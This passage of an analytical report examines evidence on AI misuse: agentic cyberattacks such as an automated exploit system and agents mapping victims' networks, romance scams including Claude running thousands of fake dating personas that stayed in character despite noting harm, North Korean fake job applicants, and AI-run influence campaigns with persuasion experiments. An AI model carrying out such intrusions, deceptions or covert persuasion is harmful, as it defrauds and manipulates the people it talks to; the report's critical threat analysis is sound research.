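Anthropic notes that these criminals often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal and left it to find the valuable data. This is a change from 2025, when, according to Anthropic, the extortionist GTG-2002 was still directing the operation.

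Google investigated a similar attack from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems used a coding chatbot and a set of prepared instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours, according to CyberInsider. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that thousands of credentials were stolen and that the agents fixed their own technical problems without an operator. The attack ran from the first victim's network, which made the traffic look legitimate.

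The six hours do not include the original break-in or the time spent preparing the instructions. That is still fast, because it covers building the operation as well as running it. Anthropic says free, publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding that GTG-1002's operators had to build themselves.

None of this shows how common AI use is among attackers. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a statement by John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, who added "in some capacity". That is a sensible working assumption for defenders, but it is not a measurement, and it would cover an attacker who only asked a chatbot to translate an email.

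### Google's claim of a fully automated attack

As of February 2026, Google had seen no agents in real operations. On 16 November it reported that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Its investigators had found an exposed server with a system they call exploit_agent, which monitors updates to widely used software and works out which flaw each update repairs. It then writes an exploit and attacks computers that don't yet have the update.

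Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. But in the sentence he quotes, Google claims only that attackers managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which does not cover what happened after the break-in. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, a news story for The Hill, reports that Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

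These accounts are consistent if a person set the system up and it then found and attacked computers unattended. The server's files included a note in Russian on where to enter account keys, so somebody had to start it. The files can show what the software was able to do, and the victims' data among them shows that some attacks worked, but it is hard to prove from them that nobody ever intervened.

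The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not say how many organisations the system had broken into. Google named no group or government behind the system, and based the description "Russian-speaking" on comments in the code.

Otto writes that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to this rise, but the count covers all attackers, whether or not they used AI. exploit_agent is also a poor explanation for the rise, because it works from published patches, and a flaw that has been patched is no longer a zero-day.

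The same report illustrates how often AI-written attacks fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thought AI had probably written them. Mass attackers can tolerate such errors, as Carlini and colleagues argued, but defenders have to sort the working exploits from the useless ones.

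Google also found that the tools traded stealth for speed and left many traces, so security teams could often recognise the activity. Hultquist said that attackers were mostly targeting known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and in greater numbers. The report also promoted Google's own AI defence products.

### Unit 42's count from the victims' side

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reached similar conclusions by studying intrusions. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026, with victims in fields including government, logistics and agriculture.

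In every campaign, the attackers first got in through a vulnerable web application and planted a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a web server. They handed over to an agent only after that. In one campaign, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands while it mapped the victim's cloud systems, website and databases. It averaged one new command every 10.5 seconds, too fast for a person to read each result and decide what to do next. Another campaign lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands.

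The agents' scripts contained section headings and notes about their reasoning, which a human intruder in a hurry has little reason to write. Investigators who examine victims' systems usually have to guess at the role of AI, but a long series of such scripts is fairly good evidence of an agent. That may change, since Google expects attacks of this kind to become harder to detect.

Unit 42 had published two other cases that autumn. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in under ten hours. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026) covers break-ins that used Cairn, an open-source agent framework. Four days later, Google reported that an attacker had used the same framework against an American aerospace organisation. The two companies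 may have seen some of the same incidents, but both found them without an AI provider's private records. That makes the spread of agents much easier to believe than it was when GTG-1002 was the main example.

### Searching systems and persuading people

Put side by side, these cases show how uneven the evidence is.

| Case | What agents searched | Persuasion of people |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | email and remote access systems, public sources | agents ran the phishing sites and sent the emails |
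| GTG-10007 | systems of about 50 organisations, public military and government material | none described |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | apps, code and victims' cloud systems | phishing and phone calls, with no clear role for agents |
| Six-hour credential theft | systems that might hold credentials | none described |
| exploit_agent | software updates and unrepaired computers | not needed to get in |
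| Unit 42's ten or more campaigns | victims' networks, cloud systems and databases | not needed to get in |

Six entries in the middle column come from three companies with different kinds of data, so automated reconnaissance of computer systems is well established. Only GTG-20006 clearly involves agents in phishing, and Anthropic's account of it mostly covers the mechanics of phishing rather than the persuasion.

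Part of the difference probably reflects what investigators can see. Scanning and break-ins leave records on the victim's machines, but investigators can rarely tell from an email whether a model wrote it. AI companies see only how their own models are used, and they can mistake a criminal for a paying customer. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist, for example, used access keys stolen from legitimate users to run their attacks. So the small number of persuasion cases is weak evidence that attackers rarely automate persuasion.

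But there are also practical reasons to start with systems. A computer responds to a failed attack within seconds, so an agent can correct its mistake and try again. A person who ignores an email gives the agent nothing to learn from, and one who reports it may end the campaign. Attackers who can find exposed passwords and unpatched software in bulk often don't need to persuade anyone. Even GTG-20006 didn't have to email the hotel guests first, because it could reach them through the Wi-Fi. But a fraudster who wants people's savings has to persuade them, because the victim must agree to make the payment.

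## Romance scams and false job applicants

A romance scammer may chat with the same person every day for weeks before asking for money, much as some spies build rapport before sending a malicious link, so most of the labour is in the conversation. North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false names also have to keep their employer deceived for as long as they want the salary.

By 2025 romance scammers and false job applicants were using AI every day. In most documented cases a person still ran the conversation, and the model translated or suggested replies. The main exception is a network of dating apps on which Claude, playing thousands of invented people, talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026.

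### Who does what in a scam compound

Romance baiting combines a false friendship or love affair with a fake investment. Many people call it "pig butchering", a name some researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the labour involved. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 had been low-level scammers, mostly people whom criminal groups had trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia and forced to work. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

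The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call hook, line and sinker. In the hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers, for instance by pretending to have texted a wrong number, and find out who has money and who seems lonely or trusting. In the line, they chat with promising targets for weeks or months and gradually mention their own success as investors. Once a victim trusts the worker, senior staff take over for the sinker. They persuade the victim to put money into a fake trading platform, display invented profits, often allow a small withdrawal, and then press for much larger sums.

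In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and the line. The remaining 13% handled the sinker, management, money laundering and technical systems. The 87% figure comes from this division alone, though the paper's abstract applies it to scam labour in general.

Workers drop anyone who seems poor, doubtful or slow to reply, for the same reason Herley's targeted attacker has to be selective. If a model did the chatting for almost nothing, the scammers could keep talking to people they now give up on. The Myanmar division could in principle reach the same number of victims with 39 people instead of 300, although those 39 would still have to extract and launder the money.

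### ChatGPT in the compounds

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers mostly used it to translate, adjust the tone of messages and draft replies from the chat history. One worker, who spoke no English, said, "It is all ChatGPT now." Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

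The result of 34 out of 34 shows that the practice was normal in the compounds the researchers could reach. It isn't an estimate for the whole industry, because they found these people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts.

Fewer than 35% of the 34 described anything more ambitious, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Some operations had bots send the first greetings, but nobody reported a model running the line stage on its own. Insiders said the main reason was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. As with phishing, automation saves less where labour is cheap, and forced labour is an extreme case.

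Gressel and colleagues nevertheless consider full automation inevitable, because model prices keep falling and police raids make it risky to keep a building full of workers. Their interviews support a weaker forecast, that models will take over more of the hook and line stages. Insiders wanted people to handle the sinker stage because it requires improvisation and one mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

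### A week of conversation with a model

The same team tested whether a model could carry out the line stage. Ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out. The other 22 each spent seven days chatting on WhatsApp with two partners, a person and a model, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The researchers told them that both partners were people. All the conversations were platonic.

The model was mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with scaffolding that timed its replies, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training in scammers' methods. The model and the human partners followed similar week-long plans based on real scam playbooks.

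Afterwards the participants rated each partner on several standard trust scales. The model scored higher on all of them.

| What the scale measured | p-value of the model's lead |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 |
| Overall trust (average of the scales) | 0.007 |
| Feeling of connection | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | 0.085 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The model's lead on emotional trust is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, while the evidence on reliability is weaker. A p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap.

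On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. The model succeeded with 46% of participants (ten people) and the human partners with 18% (four people). The paper describes the model's rate as significantly higher but reports no test of the difference. Because everyone received both requests, the result of such a test would depend on how many people agreed to both. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the model's, 0.07 if only three did, and 0.18 if none did.

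The two partners also recommended different apps. The people suggested a puzzle game, while the model suggested a productivity app that its persona had been mentioning for two days and said it had helped improve. Some participants may have preferred the productivity app or found the story behind it more natural.

The human partners were a weak benchmark, as in the 2024 phishing experiment. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat. But the model had the advantage of being attentive all the time. One participant called it "a very good listener", and participants sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. This advantage would matter in a real compound, where each worker handles dozens of chats.

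After the week ended, the researchers told participants that one of their partners was an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which one. The paper attributes this to hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Hindsight bias can't fully explain the result, because participants guessed before being told which partner was the AI, so they must have had real clues. Some had even become suspicious during the week and then accepted the model's excuses. People can apparently spot a model once they have a reason to compare, but a scam victim has no second partner to compare it with.

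### From installing an app to losing savings

Victims of romance baiting have to sign up to a fake trading platform, so the request in the study resembles one step of the scam. The study is reasonable evidence that a model can bring some people to the point where a senior scammer would take over.

The 46% result is much weaker evidence of whether those people would hand over money. The app was free and harmless and came from an official store. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to think their suggestions were safe. A person deciding whether to invest savings has more reason to hesitate, may ask relatives or a bank for advice, and usually has to agree several times before the loss becomes large. Multiplying the 46% by a typical victim's loss would therefore be a mistake.

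The study also required participants to keep chatting for a week. Most people who get a text from a stranger can ignore it, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would reach the line stage. The researchers note this limit and that real scams often last for months.

### OpenAI's findings on scam centres

AI companies have trouble recognising romance baiting from the messages alone, because each message looks friendly. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 week-long scam conversations and ran them through three commercial content filters. One filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations and the other two flagged 2% or less, always for the wrong reason. In one case, a filter classified an affectionate joke as harassment. As might be expected, some investigations began with outside tips. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to one network, and an independent researcher led Anthropic to a service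 for romance scammers.

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (February 2025) describes accounts that probably belonged to a compound in Cambodia. The scammers looked for men over 40, often in medical professions, and commented on their social media posts, frequently about golf. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and the victim's language. They seem to have done only shallow research on each target, since some of the posts they replied to were months or years old. Many attempts failed, and some targets told the scammers they had recognized the scam.

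Eight months later, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) described more networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Like the hackers OpenAI tracked, most were adding AI to schemes they already ran. One network texted people invitations to an investment group on WhatsApp. The scammers had written the group's entire conversation, in which supposed investors discussed their trades, and translated it from Chinese in one piece. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work such as assigning desks and dormitory beds.

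According to the same case study, people use ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month, which OpenAI estimates is up to three times as often as scammers use it. OpenAI did not explain how it calculated this ratio, which would be too high if the company missed many scammers. Even an accurate ratio would not show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes. A scammer can send one translated message to thousands of people, while a person who checks a message usually protects only themselves and might not have fallen for it anyway.

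OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most automated scam centre the company has reported. The operation, which very likely ran from Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which passed the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, automated messages and people using ChatGPT continued the conversation. A "mentor" then pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks.

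In this case the mentors also used ChatGPT for the sinker, to write and translate the messages that demanded money. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, although the caption in OpenAI's report gives $12,000. People still calculated the final sum to take from each victim, and ChatGPT compiled the sums into daily reports.

OpenAI first says that the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later in the report says only that the scammers may have been in contact with hundreds of targets at a time, and that it could not verify their claims. The later description is safer to rely on. OpenAI also thought that targeted advertising, rather than the AI-written text, did much to bring in victims.

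OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) gives the best sign that models had not replaced scam workers, because the Cambodian network it describes was still recruiting people to talk to targets. The network combined romance, investment and gambling scams with police impersonation, and may have been in contact with hundreds of targets. It used ChatGPT for personas, translation and forged documents. It also used ChatGPT to advertise jobs for "chatters", with flights and meals included, and kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some users discussed escape attempts.

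### Dating apps full of invented people

In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot that supplied romance scammers with messages and images. It offered several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, meaning customers rather than victims. They still had to ask for each message and send it themselves.

In a case from April 2026, according to Anthropic, an app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude, which held the conversations on its own. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day.

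The studio also paid real people for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude could not, mainly appearing live on video and convincing users that the app was genuine. But they often just chose from three suggested replies generated by another company's model.

The studio could automate so much probably because it made money by keeping users talking. Users had a limited allowance of messages and bought coins to get more, so the studio didn't need a specialist to persuade them to hand over their savings. Each user probably lost far less than a typical victim of romance baiting, but Anthropic published no figures for losses or revenue.

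This is the strongest published evidence that a model can carry on deceptive conversations with thousands of people at once. It doesn't show how many of them were fooled, and the studio's software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Some of these users had told it about a serious illness or acute distress.

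### North Korean workers in remote jobs

The North Korean government sends IT workers to find remote jobs at foreign companies under stolen or invented identities. Their salaries provide the government with money that international sanctions are meant to block. CBS News' *North Korea duped U.S. companies in tech-worker scheme to fund weapons program* reports that the scheme involved thousands of workers.

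At the application stage, AI helps false applicants look like suitable candidates. OpenAI's February case study, *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), describes accounts that tailored résumés and cover letters to particular vacancies and invented people to act as referees. OpenAI could not confirm the users' nationality but found that their behaviour matched the North Korean scheme. A June case study with the same main title, OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), reports that similar groups were trying to automate résumé writing. A core group also seemed to be hiring contractors, some perhaps in Africa, to fill in applications.

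In interviews, applicants used ChatGPT to answer technical and personal questions. According to The Record, Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, found that workers and their helpers also used AI services to translate speech and text in real time and to transcribe conversations. Okta thought these tools let a fairly small number of helpers arrange interviews for many candidates. Other security companies had seen applicants use deepfake video, which replaces the person's face on screen.

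Most of the AI use came after the worker was hired. Anthropic estimated that about 80% of these workers' activity on Claude was consistent with holding a job. By task, 61% concerned the visible part of websites and apps, 3% the systems behind them, 26% other programming and 10% preparation for interviews. The workers also needed help with messages to colleagues. OpenAI saw requests for cover stories to explain why someone avoided video calls or worked odd hours.

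Unlike the victim of a romance scam, an employer who hires a false applicant gets something in return. The employer is deceived about who does the work, but the code may be perfectly usable.

North Korean IT workers used to need years of training, which limited how many the government could send. Anthropic says AI has removed that limit, and that people who can't write basic code or professional English now pass interviews and keep their jobs. This is plausible for some of them, but their requests to Claude don't show what they could do without it, since many competent programmers also give it routine work. The sample questions in Anthropic's report, some of them very elementary, are simulated.

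### How large the job scheme is

The scheme was already large before these tools existed, though they may have helped it grow since. A US government advisory from May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, said that individual workers could earn up to $300,000 a year and that together they brought in hundreds of millions of dollars.

The US Justice Department's April 2026 announcement, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, describes one of the best documented cases. From about 2021 to October 2024, the conspirators used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. They earned North Korea over $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One worker's access led to the theft of export-controlled files from a defence contractor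 in California.

The two men ran "laptop farms", for which one was sentenced to nine years and the other to seven years and eight months. They and their helpers kept hundreds of company computers in American homes so that the workers could operate them from abroad and appear to be in the country. Even if a model writes the résumés, such a scheme still needs people to receive the laptops. Their help remained a substantial cost. The Justice Department says that the American helpers received nearly $700,000, about a seventh of what the scheme earned for North Korea. In its announcement, the department doesn't attribute any of the scheme's success to AI.

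Another set of cases, announced in November 2025, affected more than 136 companies and brought in over $2.2 million, according to NE Herald's *North Korea’s high-tech crime ring busted*. Besides collecting salaries, some workers have stolen their employers' data and demanded money for it, according to the Justice Department. It also describes a June 2025 case in which workers at a blockchain company in Atlanta stole virtual currency worth about $900,000.

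The figure most often used to show growth comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which found that North Korean workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in 12 months (Fortune, 2025). That was an increase of 220%, which implies about 100 companies the year before. Fortune attributes most of the workers' success to automation of the steps needed to get and keep a job. The increase is probably real, but some of it may reflect better detection, because employers had also become more alert to the scheme. The count therefore can't show how much of the growth came from AI.

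Heavy use of AI is also risky for the workers. OpenAI pointed out that they had shown the company how their whole operation worked by using its models at every step.

### Cloned voices

Published evidence on cloned voices is thinner than the evidence on text. The FBI's first count of crimes involving AI lists 22,364 complaints for 2025. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the count covers voice clones together with fake profiles, identity documents and videos. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says the count includes calls in which a cloned voice poses as a relative in distress. Neither source gives a separate number for voice clones, and such a number would be hard to trust because a frightened person on the phone usually can't tell a clone from an actor or a bad connection.

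Cases from the two schemes mostly involve faces rather than voices. Insiders at the scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that a whole team could share one persona by using face-swapping software for its occasional video calls. The researchers' category for this practice also covers voices, but all the examples they quote concern faces or photographs. OpenAI did not see any of the suspected North Korean applicants use its speech-to-speech tools.

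In the clearest documented case involving the voices of real, identifiable people, the purpose was propaganda, not money. Anthropic found that a user working alongside an Iranian security unit had built a system on Claude that cloned the voices of three Iranian writers. The user was also preparing material for the succession to Iran's supreme leader.

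## Social media influence campaigns run by language models

An influence operation is an attempt to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. As in romance fraud, much of the work is inventing people, keeping their stories consistent and deciding every day what each of them does. Since 2025, operators have delegated a good deal of this work to language models.

In experiments, models change political opinions more than skilled people do. But most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed reached few real people, and the widest audiences were ones that radio stations and state media already had.

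### Influence for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that sold political influence through more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had a persona with its own political leaning. Claude kept the personas consistent and wrote their replies in the appropriate language.

Claude also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, depending on what the client wanted. One operator could therefore keep 100 accounts active without deciding what each of them did.

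The clients were in several countries outside the United States. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many clients there were. The clients' messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, though Anthropic could not confirm that any government was involved.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, or hundreds per persona. This is a weak measure of reach, since it may include people who never noticed that a stranger had liked their post. No post went viral, but that doesn't show that the service failed, because the operator had the personas promote moderate views over a long period rather than aim for viral posts. Anthropic gave no evidence that the service changed anyone's mind.

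### Nine campaigns and their audiences

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine more influence operations. It rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a campaign has spread. Content in Category One stays within one community on one platform, and content in higher categories reaches more platforms and a wider public.

| Operation | What the operators ran | Category | Known audience |
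|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | daily radio content and Telegram channels | Four | FM listeners and readers of local news outlets |
| Russian state media | articles and broadcast scripts for RT, Sputnik and others | not rated | about 2,000 views for one Telegram post; some text went on air |
| Three Iranian propaganda bodies | campaigns in several languages, with paid promotion on more than 100 channels | Three | no figures |
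| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | about 300 fake influencer accounts | Three | no figures |
| One operator in Bangladesh | at least 300 false news stories | Three | videos on several channels, no sign of a wider audience |
| French advertising agency | about 70 fake news sites and more than 320 X accounts | Two | little visible engagement |
| Turkish technology company, for Malaysia | about 1,000 fake X accounts | Two | millions of views on one target account, by the operators' own count |
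| Iranian opposition network | social media accounts, television, radio and a copied activist | Two | no figures |
| One operator in Kenya | posts in batches of 50 | One | no real people, as far as Anthropic could tell |

The Russian operator in the Central African Republic supplied material to a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created in 2017. Claude turned the operator's talking points into scripts and posts, and wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia. This saved the station a lot of office work, but the station already had listeners before it used Claude.

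The French agency had no such audience. It published at least 8,913 articles on its sites in about 20 languages, often rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different countries. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response. The agency may have been bad at attracting readers, but Anthropic also says it disrupted the network early. AI companies often find campaigns while the operators are still building them, which partly explains the small audiences.

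The categories are only a rough guide. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached people beyond those channels. OpenAI's description of the same category includes some signs that a campaign has reached real audiences. The scale also measures how far content spreads, which is weak evidence of whether anyone believes it.

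The Iranian opposition network came closest to persuading individuals. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people, a small audience for propaganda but one that had reason to trust the supposed sender.

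### Small audiences in OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that made an unusually elaborate attempt to look respectable. The operators promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts that ranked countries by their "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author.

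The campaign's typical posts got few views. Its Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Follower counts don't show how many followers were real people or how many read the posts.

Two campaigns that probably came from China did worse, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One posed as ordinary Americans angry that data centres were raising electricity prices, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Most of their posts got little or no response, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One. OpenAI needs data centres and benefits if people associate criticism of them with foreign propaganda, but it acknowledged that the public concern was genuine and that the campaign had not noticeably spread.

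Banning accounts doesn't necessarily stop an operator. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that a Russian operation was active again after the company had exposed it a year earlier. The operators, who seemed to work for a marketing company, also made videos with AI tools from companies other than OpenAI.

### Debates against GPT-4

None of these cases shows whether the messages would have persuaded people who read them, but researchers have tested the persuasiveness of language models in experiments. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated American political and social questions online. Each person rated a proposition from 1 to 5, argued a randomly chosen side for ten minutes, and then rated it again. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent knew the person's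 gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

The researchers compared the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate, using a human opponent without personal data as the baseline.

| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
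| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the baseline. The paper also expresses this result as 64.4%, which follows from the odds:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 0.644

This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 converted 64.4% of the people it debated. In a simpler analysis, its advantage over the human baseline was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

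About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. That would be a failure for a campaign whose personas need to pass as ordinary citizens, but GPT-4 was already an old model at the time, and newer ones may be harder to spot.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, ran a much larger study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to move them towards a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

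The average version they tested moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers then worked out how much different changes added.

| Change | Added shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 points |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
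| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 points |

Conversations were more persuasive when the model made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The claims were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But lying doesn't seem to have caused the persuasion, because another model was no more persuasive when told to invent information. The errors were probably a side effect of making so many claims.

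The first row of the table matters most for influence campaigns, because the campaigns in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports mainly published articles, posts and short comments, while the large effects in experiments came from conversations. A single message still moved opinion by about seven points, but the researchers had paid people to read it.

### Contests with expert persuaders

In 2026 an overlapping team repeated the basic test with stronger human competition. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models beat every group of human persuaders at changing political opinions:

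| Human persuaders | The models' lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Many then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. The result is therefore hard to attribute to weak or lazy opponents, although experienced salespeople or politicians might have done better. The study is not an independent replication, because several researchers had worked on the 2025 experiments.

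The models' lead came mostly from replying faster and writing more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and reply speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

A fake person on social media faces roughly the same limits, since few real users answer a comment with 300 words of statistics in under a second. An influence campaign would therefore have to give up much of the models' advantage to keep its personas believable. Each account would still argue about as well as an elite debater, if people were willing to talk to it.

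### The disagreement about personal data

Salvi and Hackenburg seemed to disagree about whether personal data makes language models more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of less than half a point.

Much of this conflict came from a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected in their *Author Correction* (2026). The size of the difference can be worked out from the earlier table:

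1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.487

The odds were thus about 49% higher when GPT-4 had personal data, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, and the p-value is 0.07 rather than 0.04. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to tell whether the data helped a great deal or not at all. The British study was large enough to measure a small gain, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points.

The headline results also come from different comparisons. Salvi's 81.2% is the result for a model with personal data against a person without it, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of using AI. Hackenburg's 0.43 points is the gain from giving a model personal data.

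The design of the debates may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi's participants argued an assigned side, so their messages revealed little about their own views. GPT-4 also had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage. In the British study, people could discuss their own views, so a model without a profile could learn what mattered to them as they talked. It also had room to include many facts. Neither study tested this explanation.

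Earlier research was just as divided. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, in studies with 1,788 participants, that messages were more influential when ChatGPT matched them to people's psychological profiles. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defended their own finding that tailoring political messages to demographic traits did not make them more persuasive, but said they expected other experiments to find a benefit. Tailoring messages to personality may work better than tailoring them to demographic traits such as age and sex.

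The best estimate is that personal data makes political conversations slightly more persuasive. This estimate shouldn't be applied to phishing, because a correct personal detail makes a false message look genuine, while a political argument can be convincing whoever sends it.

### From an opinion to a signature or a payment

People can easily change a rating on a survey without acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also affect behaviour by asking people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults and eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

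The versions that changed opinions most didn't win the most signatures. The researchers found almost no correlation between opinion change and signatures, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The difference is clearer for arguing with facts, which was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

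In one test in the 2026 contest with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Donating is real behaviour, but participants had just received the money from the researchers, and the charity was famous. As with the free app in the romance-scam experiment, people gave up very little by agreeing.

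A phishing message can get a click without changing the recipient's opinion, because a busy employee only has to mistake it for a routine message. Scores for political persuasion are therefore a poor guide to phishing. The week-long scam conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested resemble fraud more closely.

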